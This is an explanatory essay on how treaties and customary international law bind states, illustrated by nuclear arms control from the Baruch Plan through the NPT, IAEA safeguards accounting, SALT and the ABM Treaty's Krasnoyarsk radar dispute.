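# Treaties and Customary Law in the Control of Nuclear Weapons and AI

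## How treaties and customary rules bind states

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. Most of it consists of treaties and customary international law. A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that is governed by international law. Treaties are also called "conventions", "protocols" or "covenants". Customary international law is unwritten and arises where states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Governments have turned to both since 1945 to contain the danger of nuclear weapons, and in the past decade or so they have begun to try the same for artificial intelligence (AI). No world parliament can impose rules on every state, so the reach of these rules depends largely on which states agree to them.

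Lawyers treat Article 38 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* as the standard list of the sources of international law, although it formally instructs only that court. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the United Nations' principal court and hears disputes between states. Under Article 38, it applies treaties whose rules the disputing states have expressly recognised, custom "as evidence of a general practice accepted as law", and general principles of law. It uses earlier judgments and scholars' writings only as aids to finding the rules. Crawford's *Sources of International Law* adds that the sources influence each other in practice.

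Treaties and customary rules both depend on consent, but to different degrees. A treaty binds a state because that state agreed to it. A customary rule may also bind a state that stayed silent while the practice became law. This is why foreign ministries take care to protest even against acts that do their states no immediate harm.

### The life of a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making, interpreting and leaving treaties. It entered into force in January 1980 and has 119 parties, according to the United Nations. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Under Article 4, the convention covers only treaties that states concluded after it came into force for them, which excludes the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). However, LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* notes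 that the convention largely wrote down customary rules that already existed. Those customary rules still govern older treaties and states outside the convention.

Negotiators first have to settle a treaty's text. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, every state that took part in the drafting must consent to the text's adoption. At an international conference, however, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The choice of rule can decide the outcome of a negotiation. Some disarmament forums work by consensus, which lets any participating state block a decision by formally objecting.

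Adopting a treaty settles its text but does not bind any state to it. Signing normally does not bind a state either, although states can agree that it will. A state that has signed usually consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty later, which gives its government time to take the text to parliament. In the meantime, Article 18 requires the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Article 18 does not require the state to comply with the treaty itself. For example, if two states sign a treaty that will freeze their missile stocks at the level they hold on the day it enters into force, a signatory that doubled its stock before that day would not exceed any limit, because none would apply yet, but it would probably breach Article 18.

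A treaty begins to bind its parties when it enters into force. Its drafters can set any condition for this, usually a number of ratifications. They may also require ratification by particular states, which lets any one of them block the whole treaty. If the drafters set no condition, every negotiating state must consent before the treaty enters into force. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties then obliges the parties to perform the treaty in good faith, and Article 27 bars a party from using its domestic law to excuse a failure to do so.

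A state that wants most of a treaty but not all of it can attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies certain provisions for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other parties that raise no objection within twelve months count as having accepted it. A state that exempts itself from a clause cannot hold the accepting parties to that clause either. If only a few states negotiated the treaty, and each agreed on the condition that all would apply the whole text, a reservation needs the acceptance of every party. This rule probably applies to arms-control treaties with few parties, where an exemption for one side could upset the bargain.

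Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must give a treaty's terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They must also consider later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, and later practice that shows the parties agree on its meaning. They may use the drafting history only to confirm a reading, or when the text is obscure or leads to an absurd result. Parties can therefore apply an existing term to a new technology without amending the treaty, provided they agree that the term covers it.

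Amending a multilateral treaty is harder because an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. The old and new versions may then both be in force, with different members, though some treaties have simplified procedures that avoid this. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent, and Article 35 requires that a non-party accept any obligation expressly in writing. A ban on a dangerous activity can therefore be in force without binding the one state that pursues it.

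A state can leave a treaty under the treaty's withdrawal clause, which sets the terms and notice for departure. The NPT has such a clause. A state can also leave any treaty at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The departing state must then give at least twelve months' notice. Withdrawal ends the state's future obligations under the treaty, but it does not undo earlier legal consequences or remove any duty the state also owes under customary law.

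A state may also suspend or terminate a treaty under Article 60 if another party commits a material breach, meaning an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may do so alone. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement, while a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Another rule covers treaties in which one party's breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament is the standard example. If one member secretly arms, each of the others may suspend its own obligations. This rule is fair to each state, but it endangers the treaty because a single violation can release all the other parties from their obligations.

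A state might invoke Article 62, on changed circumstances, when technology overtakes a treaty, but the article is deliberately narrow. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach produced. A party that invokes breach or changed circumstances must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months before acting. If the others object and no solution follows within a year, the convention provides for conciliation, but parties have a right to go to the ICJ only in disputes about peremptory norms.

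A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, is a rule that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. Only a later rule of the same rank can change it. Any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, even if the treaty came first.

### How custom forms

The leading case on custom began in 1967, when West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands asked the ICJ which rules governed the division of the North Sea continental shelf between them. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted equidistance, a boundary on which every point is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. Because the German coast curves inwards, the equidistance lines on either side would have converged and left West Germany a small share. Article 6 of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf contained the equidistance method, but West Germany had signed the convention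 without ratifying it. Its neighbours therefore had to argue that the method bound West Germany as custom.

Denmark and the Netherlands lost by 11 votes to 6, according to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*. The International Court of Justice (1969) accepted that a treaty rule can become custom, even quickly. But practice must be "both extensive and virtually uniform", include the states whose interests are specially affected, and show a general recognition that a legal obligation is involved. The two governments cited some fifteen boundaries. More than half of the states concerned were or soon became parties to the 1958 convention, so they were presumably just applying it. For the rest, the court found "not a shred of evidence" that they had drawn equidistant lines because they thought the law required it. The court noted that states observe many courtesies of ceremony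 and protocol almost without fail, yet feel no legal duty to do so.

A customary rule requires both a practice among states and *opinio juris*, their belief that the practice is legally required or permitted rather than merely convenient. The fullest modern guide to this test is the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), sixteen conclusions by the International Law Commission, the expert body that helps the General Assembly codify international law. The Commission calls for separate proof of each element.

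State practice can consist of words or actions, such as diplomatic protests, national statutes and troop movements. Deliberate restraint also counts, but it is hard to tell whether a state held back out of legal duty or prudence. This question divided states over the decades of nuclear non-use considered in the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Secret conduct does not count until other states know of it, and the conduct of companies counts only to the extent that governments endorse it or react to it. No fixed period has to pass before a customary rule forms, though the United Nations International Law Commission rejects the idea of "instant custom".

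The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be universal. It must include the practice of specially affected states, those "particularly involved in the relevant activity" or most likely to be concerned with the rule. For a rule on navigation, these are coastal states and the states whose flags ships fly. For a rule on foreign investment, they are the countries that export or receive capital. The Commission stresses that the term does not refer to the relative power of states. The term is harder to apply to weapons, because the few states that possess a weapon have an obvious claim to be specially affected by a ban on it, but the states within its range also have a claim. The Commission's wording could cover both groups, and whether a custom exists can depend on which group is counted.

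A single state can also exempt itself from a customary rule by openly rejecting it while it is forming. The rule then does not apply to that state, called a persistent objector, for as long as it maintains its objection. The state must object clearly, make its objection known to other states, and repeat it whenever silence might be taken as acceptance. It cannot start objecting after the rule has formed. The United Nations commentary gives the example of states that resisted the 12-mile territorial sea while the rule was emerging and preferred limits of three, four or six miles. If a significant number of states object, the rule never forms because there is no general practice.

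A treaty can affect custom in three ways, which the Commission distinguishes by timing. It may codify a custom that already exists. It may crystallise an emerging one by giving it a definite shape around which practice then settles. Or it may generate a new custom, when states that the treaty does not bind begin to follow its rule as law. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, the International Court of Justice treated President Truman's 1945 proclamation that the United States had rights over the continental shelf off its shores as the starting point of the law on the subject. The opening articles of the 1958 convention reflected this principle and allowed no reservations. Article 6, on equidistance, did allow them, and the judges took this as a sign that its drafters had not thought equidistance a general rule.

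Generating new custom from a treaty is the hardest of the three routes, partly because the parties' conduct among themselves proves little when the treaty already explains it. The best evidence comes from non-parties, and the more successful a treaty is, the fewer of them remain. The United Nations commission gives some weight to near-universal membership, but the attitude of the states still outside the treaty also matters. If those states practise what the treaty forbids, wide membership is not enough to establish a customary rule.

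### Soft law, and one promise in three forms

Soft law consists of declarations, resolutions and guidelines that state expectations but are not legally binding. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the states meant to create obligations under international law, not on its title, since a treaty is a treaty "whatever its particular designation".

Suppose two imaginary states, Norland and Sudria, ratify a treaty that requires a day's warning before test-firing a rocket across the sea they share with a third state, Estmark, which does not join. If Norland fires without warning, it breaks the law towards Sudria, which may demand redress and, if the breach is material, suspend the treaty. Estmark has no claim. Norland can end its future obligations by using the treaty's withdrawal clause. Now suppose there is no treaty, but states that fire rockets have for years warned everyone in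 the flight path and have said that the law requires them to. Norland then owes Estmark a warning too, and it cannot end this obligation by giving notice. It could have avoided being bound only by objecting while the rule was forming. Finally, suppose the three presidents merely declared at a summit that they would give warning. If Norland fires without warning, it breaks a political promise but does not break the law. Its neighbours may protest or cancel a state visit, but they may not suspend any of their own legal obligations in response.

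Governments can agree on a declaration in weeks because it needs no ratification, and some will make promises in it that they would refuse to make in a treaty. A declaration can also help a customary rule form. A vote for a resolution presented as a statement of existing law may be evidence of *opinio juris*, while a vote against it or an abstention may be evidence to the contrary. The United Nations commission holds, however, that a resolution cannot create custom by itself, and that it does not prove a rule exists where state practice is absent or inconsistent.

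### Enforcement without a world police

States keep many of their agreements because they want the other side to keep them too. This reciprocity works well where each party can withhold something the other values, such as landing rights or market access. It works less well for dangerous technologies, because if one party to a weapons ban builds the weapon, the others reciprocate by building it too, which is what the treaty was meant to prevent. Reputation also restrains states, since a government that breaks one promise may find it harder to persuade others to accept the next, though the strength of this effect is difficult to measure.

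International law also allows an injured state to respond to another state's breach with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a trade obligation. Under the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), countermeasures may be used only to induce the violator to comply. They must be commensurate with the injury (Article 51) and should be reversible as far as possible. They may not involve force. Countermeasures favour powerful states, because a small state that suspends its obligations towards a large one may hurt mainly itself.

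Courts can decide disputes only between states that have agreed to let them. West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands took their dispute to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) by special agreement. States can also accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance, though only towards others that have accepted the same obligation, according to the ICJ's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022). They often attach conditions. Iceland's declaration of February 2026 requires reciprocity, limits the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about the law of the sea, and lasts only until Iceland gives notice of withdrawal. It is recorded in the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* entry of the Verdragenbank, a Dutch government register. The same register lists the United Kingdom among the states with declarations, but not Russia or the United States, and China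 is absent from the United Nations list.

The UN Security Council has real coercive power because it can impose sanctions or authorise force. A state may turn to it if its opponent ignores an ICJ judgment. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, can each veto the Council's substantive decisions. In 1986 the ICJ ruled against the United States over its support for armed rebels in Nicaragua. That October, the United States vetoed a draft Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment.

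## The first nuclear treaties, 1945 to 1970

Governments first tried to bring nuclear weapons under a treaty in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and the Security Council veto was already in dispute. That January, less than six months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission. It asked the commission to propose ways to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, remove atomic bombs from national arsenals and protect states that complied from states that cheated.

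### The Baruch Plan

Reactor fuel and bomb material come from the same ores and go through the same early processing, so an inspector at a plant may be unable to tell which one its owner wants. A panel of consultants to the US State Department, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal and guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspecting national plants would not give enough security. Their report of March 1946 proposed that an international authority own and run the dangerous plants instead.

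Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, adopted most of this scheme and presented it to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb. States and companies could run research reactors and carry out other safe activities under its licence. Only the authority would do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to know more than anyone else to recognise misuse. International ownership would also simplify inspection, because a dangerous plant run by anyone else would be illegal whatever its purpose.

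Baruch added a demand that the treaty fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or obstructing its staff, and that no state be able to veto them. He reckoned that a government that seized a plant could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, Lilienthal and his colleagues unanimously opposed sanctions as unworkable. They saw their plan as a way to warn other states of a seizure, giving them about a year to respond, if necessary by going to war.

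The American delegation argued that the proposal left the UN Charter intact, since states would give up the veto freely by joining the treaty, and only for atomic matters. The argument was sound under treaty law, but the United States was asking the Soviet Union to accept something it had itself refused a year earlier. Wu recounts that American officials had insisted on a veto during the drafting of the Charter because they would not let the Council send American troops into action without their government's consent.

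Under the American plan, control would come before disarmament. The authority would take over in stages, beginning with a survey of raw materials. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system was working, and American officials never gave a date for this. Truman told Baruch privately that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

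### The Soviet counter-proposal

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. The parties to his draft convention would promise never to use atomic weapons, stop producing and storing them, and destroy all existing stocks within three months of the convention taking effect. Within six months they would pass laws to punish violators. States would set up a system of control only after that, and the veto would stay.

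Gromyko defended this order two years later, in the debate recorded in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He argued that control makes sense only as a way of enforcing a ban, so states must agree on the ban first. He answered the objection that a state might secretly break a ban without controls by saying that the same is true of every treaty. That reply was weak, because a state that secretly broke a trade agreement would gain some money, while one that hid a few atomic bombs from disarmed rivals could threaten to destroy their cities.

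Each side proposed an order of steps that would have left the other exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign officials and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had its weapons. If the United States had then found the controls inadequate, the Soviet Union could not have recovered its secrecy or the lost time. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, before any inspector had started work. It had already sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies.

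The Soviet position shifted a little. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But the Soviet delegation would accept only periodic visits to declared plants, and the commission's majority complained that it offered almost nothing on how to find hidden ones. According to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky later said that a ban and a control system should be concluded at the same time. By then the two sides also disagreed strongly about who should own the plants.

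The commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune). The vote had little effect, because the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In May 1948 the commission reported a deadlock. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

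### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway points out that Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Decades later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

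Others blame the plan's terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Gromyko said much the same in 1948, when he called the proposed authority an international trust run by American business. His suspicion had some basis, since the consultants had reassured Washington that if the system collapsed during the transition, all the working plants and the people who knew how to run them would be on American soil.

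Wu puts more weight on the American approach, which was to design a plan that would work technically, with little thought to whether the Soviet Union could accept it. In her account, the Americans also missed an opportunity in 1947, when the Soviet Union suggested that the control agency might make some decisions by majority vote. The opportunity was probably small, since majority voting within the agency would not have settled who could punish a great power.

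These explanations are compatible, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined". They find that the American administration had itself lost hope in international control by mid-1946, though they caution that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The evidence of Stalin's intentions is the hardest to dismiss, because it includes what his government was building as well as what its diplomats said. A fairer plan might have embarrassed him, but it probably would not have stopped the Soviet programme. A lack of procedure did not cause the failure either, since the UN had a commission and two rival proposals within a year of Hiroshima.

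### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

For more than a decade after these talks, governments did not agree on any limits to their nuclear arsenals. Public alarm about fallout led them to consider a narrower measure, a ban on testing. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, in radioactive ash, and one of its crew died that September. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on a test ban in Geneva in October 1958. All three soon paused testing during the negotiations, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

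Underground tests were the main obstacle to a ban on all nuclear tests. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect far from the test site, but a small underground explosion may produce only a tremor. The instruments of the time could not always distinguish this from an earthquake, so the Americans and British wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven visits a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three and suspected that the rest were meant for spying.

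In July 1963 Khrushchev offered a test ban that excluded underground tests. Averell Harriman for the United States, Lord Hailsham for Britain and Gromyko for the Soviet Union began talks in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a text on 25 July. The talks moved quickly partly because the Western governments had proposed a draft for a limited ban in 1962. The Cuban missile crisis that October had also given Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to want an agreement. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, the US Senate consented by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

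The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also prohibits an underground explosion if the debris spreads beyond the borders of the state that carries it out. The treaty has no inspectors and sets up no organisation. The parties needed neither because they could detect the forbidden explosions from outside the testing state with aircraft, listening stations and, before long, satellites. Leaving other underground tests out of the ban therefore let the parties avoid the dispute over inspection, which remained unresolved.

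The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom have not tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere since they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. This suggests that the treaty had some effect, because their informal pause of 1958 had broken down in less than three years. France and China did not join the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

The treaty reduced fallout far more than it slowed the development of weapons. The United States conducted about 1,030 tests between 1945 and 1992, more than 800 of them underground, and the Soviet Union conducted about 500 of its 715 tests underground. Both continued to design new warheads. A country without nuclear weapons that joined the treaty would have to learn to test underground, which is more difficult and expensive, but the treaty did not prohibit it from acquiring a bomb.

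### The NPT, article by article

Ireland had been pressing for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons since 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea in 1961. By then the two superpowers had begun to share an interest in it. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading further. The treaty also required much less of them than Baruch's plan would have, since neither had to surrender a bomb or admit an inspector.

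The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states, and entered into force on 5 March 1970.

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping or encouraging non-nuclear states to make or acquire them. In Article II, non-nuclear states undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive device, and not to seek help in making them. The wording covers explosives intended for peaceful purposes, such as digging a canal, because they could also be used as bombs.

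The ban on transferring control of nuclear weapons in Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty matters to military alliances. The United States keeps nuclear bombs under American guard in several European countries, whose pilots train to deliver them in wartime. It holds that this arrangement complies with Article I because no weapon is transferred unless war breaks out, when the treaty would no longer apply. Critics reply that the treaty contains no exception for war. The United States explained its interpretation to the Soviet Union and other governments before the treaty opened for signature, which strengthens its case but did not settle the argument.

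Article III of the NPT requires each non-nuclear state to accept safeguards, meaning the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Governments had founded the agency in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and to guard against its military use. The safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including material the state produced itself. The article also bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear state unless the material will be under safeguards. The treaty does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, although all five later voluntarily opened some civilian plants to them.

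Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided a state respects Articles I and II, and it calls for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The treaty does not prohibit any particular technology, so a non-nuclear state may enrich uranium or separate plutonium under safeguards, even though both would bring it much closer to a bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 had proposed international control of these activities, but the NPT left them to individual states.

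Under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament under international control. The article sets no deadline and specifies no number of warheads. By contrast, Article III requires states to start negotiating their safeguards agreements within 180 days and to bring them into force within eighteen months of starting.

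Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify, the same five that hold vetoes in the Security Council. China was the last of them to test a bomb, in 1964. France and China did not join the treaty until 1992. A state that first tested after the 1967 cutoff cannot qualify, so India, which first tested in 1974, could join only as a non-nuclear state and would have to give up its weapons. Changing the date would take an amendment, and each of the five can block any amendment.

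Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and explain the events. The drafters took most of this from the Partial Test Ban Treaty and added the duty to notify the Council and explain. The withdrawing state judges whether its reasons are good enough, and North Korea later used the clause. Article X also gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide by majority whether to extend it. Some governments, including Italy's, had been unwilling to renounce the bomb for ever while others kept it.

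### An unequal bargain

People usually describe the NPT as an exchange. Non-nuclear states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection. In return, the nuclear-weapon states promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate on disarmament.

India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its objection is still the standard one. The treaty permanently divides states by whether they had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967. It bars new states from acquiring weapons but does not stop the five that already had them from building more. States without weapons must also accept inspections and meet deadlines, while the five are held to their obligations largely by good faith.

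The treaty's defenders reply that this account leaves out the main benefit non-nuclear states receive, which is a commitment from each other. A country that renounces the bomb gets the same promise from its neighbours, with inspectors to check it, and may be spared a regional arms race it could neither afford nor win. Defenders add that the inequality already existed, and that without the treaty there would probably have been more nuclear states and no obligation on anyone to disarm.

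The reply is convincing for a country whose rivals have also joined as non-nuclear states. It is much less convincing for India, which had fought a war with China in 1962 and, by joining, would have renounced a weapon that China could lawfully keep. The reply also does not answer the complaint about Article VI. Non-nuclear states may gain from the treaty even if the five nuclear states never disarm, but the five would still be obliged to pursue the negotiations they promised.

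### How inspectors count plutonium

Under the standard NPT safeguards agreement, which the IAEA drew up in the early 1970s, inspectors are tasked with detecting the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in good time. They do not have to prove that a state has built a bomb. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). At 90 per cent enrichment, that is about 28 kg of uranium. The plutonium figure is not especially cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg and critics have long argued that a skilled designer would need less.

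Suppose that Norland, the imaginary state of the earlier rocket example, runs a plant that turns plutonium into reactor fuel. It starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships out 380 kg, so its books show 120 kg. The operator then stops production, cleans out the equipment and measures what is there, while inspectors check the records and test a sample of the containers with their own instruments. They find 117 kg. The accounting is simple:

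Opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock = material unaccounted for

100 + 400 − 380 − 117 = 3 kg

A gap of 3 kg can occur without theft, because some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has an error. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 2 kg, which is 0.5 per cent of the plutonium received, a plant with no theft would show a gap of more than about 3.3 kg in only one year in twenty. Norland's gap is just below that limit. A gap of 8 kg would be four standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about once in 30,000 years, so the inspectors would demand an explanation.

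The method works less well at a large plant. If Norland handled 8,000 kg a year with the same percentage error, the standard deviation would be 40 kg, and the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb would be too small to distinguish from measurement error. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras, seals on containers, instruments inside the production line and more frequent partial stock checks.

How often inspectors must check nuclear material depends on how quickly a state could turn it into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA estimates that this would take one to three weeks for separated plutonium oxide, one to three months for plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel, and up to a year for low-enriched uranium. It traditionally aims to detect a diversion of these materials within one month, three months and one year respectively. Inspectors would therefore visit Norland's plant every month,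 in addition to the full annual stocktaking.

Even monthly inspections might come too late, because if Norland had everything else ready, it could finish the metal parts in three weeks, before the next visit. That is much less warning than the twelve months that Baruch had considered dangerously short. Safeguards therefore work mainly by deterrence, since a government that diverts plutonium must expect to be caught soon. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, but the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies there. The early safeguards also concentrated on material that states had declared, so a government could build a separate programme in secret, as Iraq did before 1991.

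## US–Soviet arms limits and how they were checked, 1969 to 1991

The IAEA inspected states that had promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, which owned most of the world's nuclear weapons, did not let each other's inspectors into their missile bases until 1988. They nevertheless opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969 and signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. As with the Partial Test Ban Treaty, each side would check the other's compliance from outside its territory.

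### Limits that satellites could check

The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. On land, these were mainly silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600, including those under construction. At sea, the launchers were submarine missile tubes. The United States started with 656 tubes on 41 submarines, according to a treaty history from The Aerospace Corporation (2021). It could go up to 710 tubes on 44 submarines, but only by giving up 54 older ICBM launchers.

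The SALT I negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph them. A silo takes many months to dig and cannot move, but satellites could not detect a missile in a warehouse or show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. SALT I therefore left warheads unlimited, just as both sides were learning to put several on each missile, and their warhead totals rose by thousands during the 1970s.

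The agreement also left out mobile ICBMs. The United States wanted to ban them because it doubted it could count them, but the Soviet Union refused. The American delegation therefore declared that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, though this declaration did not bind the Soviet Union.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, limited defences against missiles. Each government feared that a rival with a nationwide shield might strike first, and each could respond to a shield by building more missiles. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, at least 1,300 km apart, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty did not limit the number of early-warning radars, but each side had to place new ones on its borders, facing outwards (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017).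 A large radar deep inside a country could also guide interceptors, and because such radars take years to build, a state that already had one would have a head start on a forbidden defence.

Article XII of the ABM Treaty, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, requires each party to check compliance by "national technical means of verification", meaning satellites, radars, listening stations and other instruments that a state operates for itself. Neither party may interfere with the other's instruments or use deliberate concealment to defeat them, though neither has to change its existing building practices. A state that blinded a spy satellite would break the treaty even if it was otherwise complying. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory twelve years before the two governments agreed to leave each other's satellites alone.

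### SALT II, a treaty kept without ratification

The next agreement set equal totals and began to limit missiles with multiple warheads. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The treaty that President Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979 would have lowered the total to 2,250 by the end of 1981. It also limited launchers for ICBMs with multiple warheads to 820.

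Satellites still could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators wrote counting rules. If a state had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The rule overcounted some missiles, but it relied on flight tests, which both sides could track. The treaty also banned encrypting telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits in flight, where encryption would impede verification.

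After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II, and the treaty never entered into force. Both governments said they would respect its limits as long as the other did, and they largely did so until November 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded one of the limits. The Soviet Union never reduced its strategic delivery vehicles to 2,250, a cut required only if the treaty was in force. The United States also accused it of encrypting too much telemetry and testing a prohibited new missile. Each side's restraint depended mostly on the other's, because signing a treaty without ratifying it creates only a limited legal duty.

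### The commission and the Krasnoyarsk radar

Photographs could show a new hole in the ground but not its purpose, so the ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met privately to raise suspicions and agree on procedures for dismantling weapons. The commission could not impose penalties. In the 1970s the Americans asked about extra silos at Soviet missile fields, which turned out to be for launch control, and the Soviets complained about shelters placed over American silos during building work. According to an official American history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, every Soviet activity the United States had questioned either stopped or was acceptably explained. That was only the American judgement, and it was made before the commission's hardest case.

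In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Americans replied that its design and direction suited early warning of missiles, and by 1985 they had formally accused Moscow of violating the treaty.

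The commission did not resolve the dispute. The Soviet Union let members of the US Congress visit the site in September 1987 and stopped construction the next month. In 1988 the United States announced that it could not conclude a strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. The Soviet government agreed in September 1989 to dismantle it without conditions, and a month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

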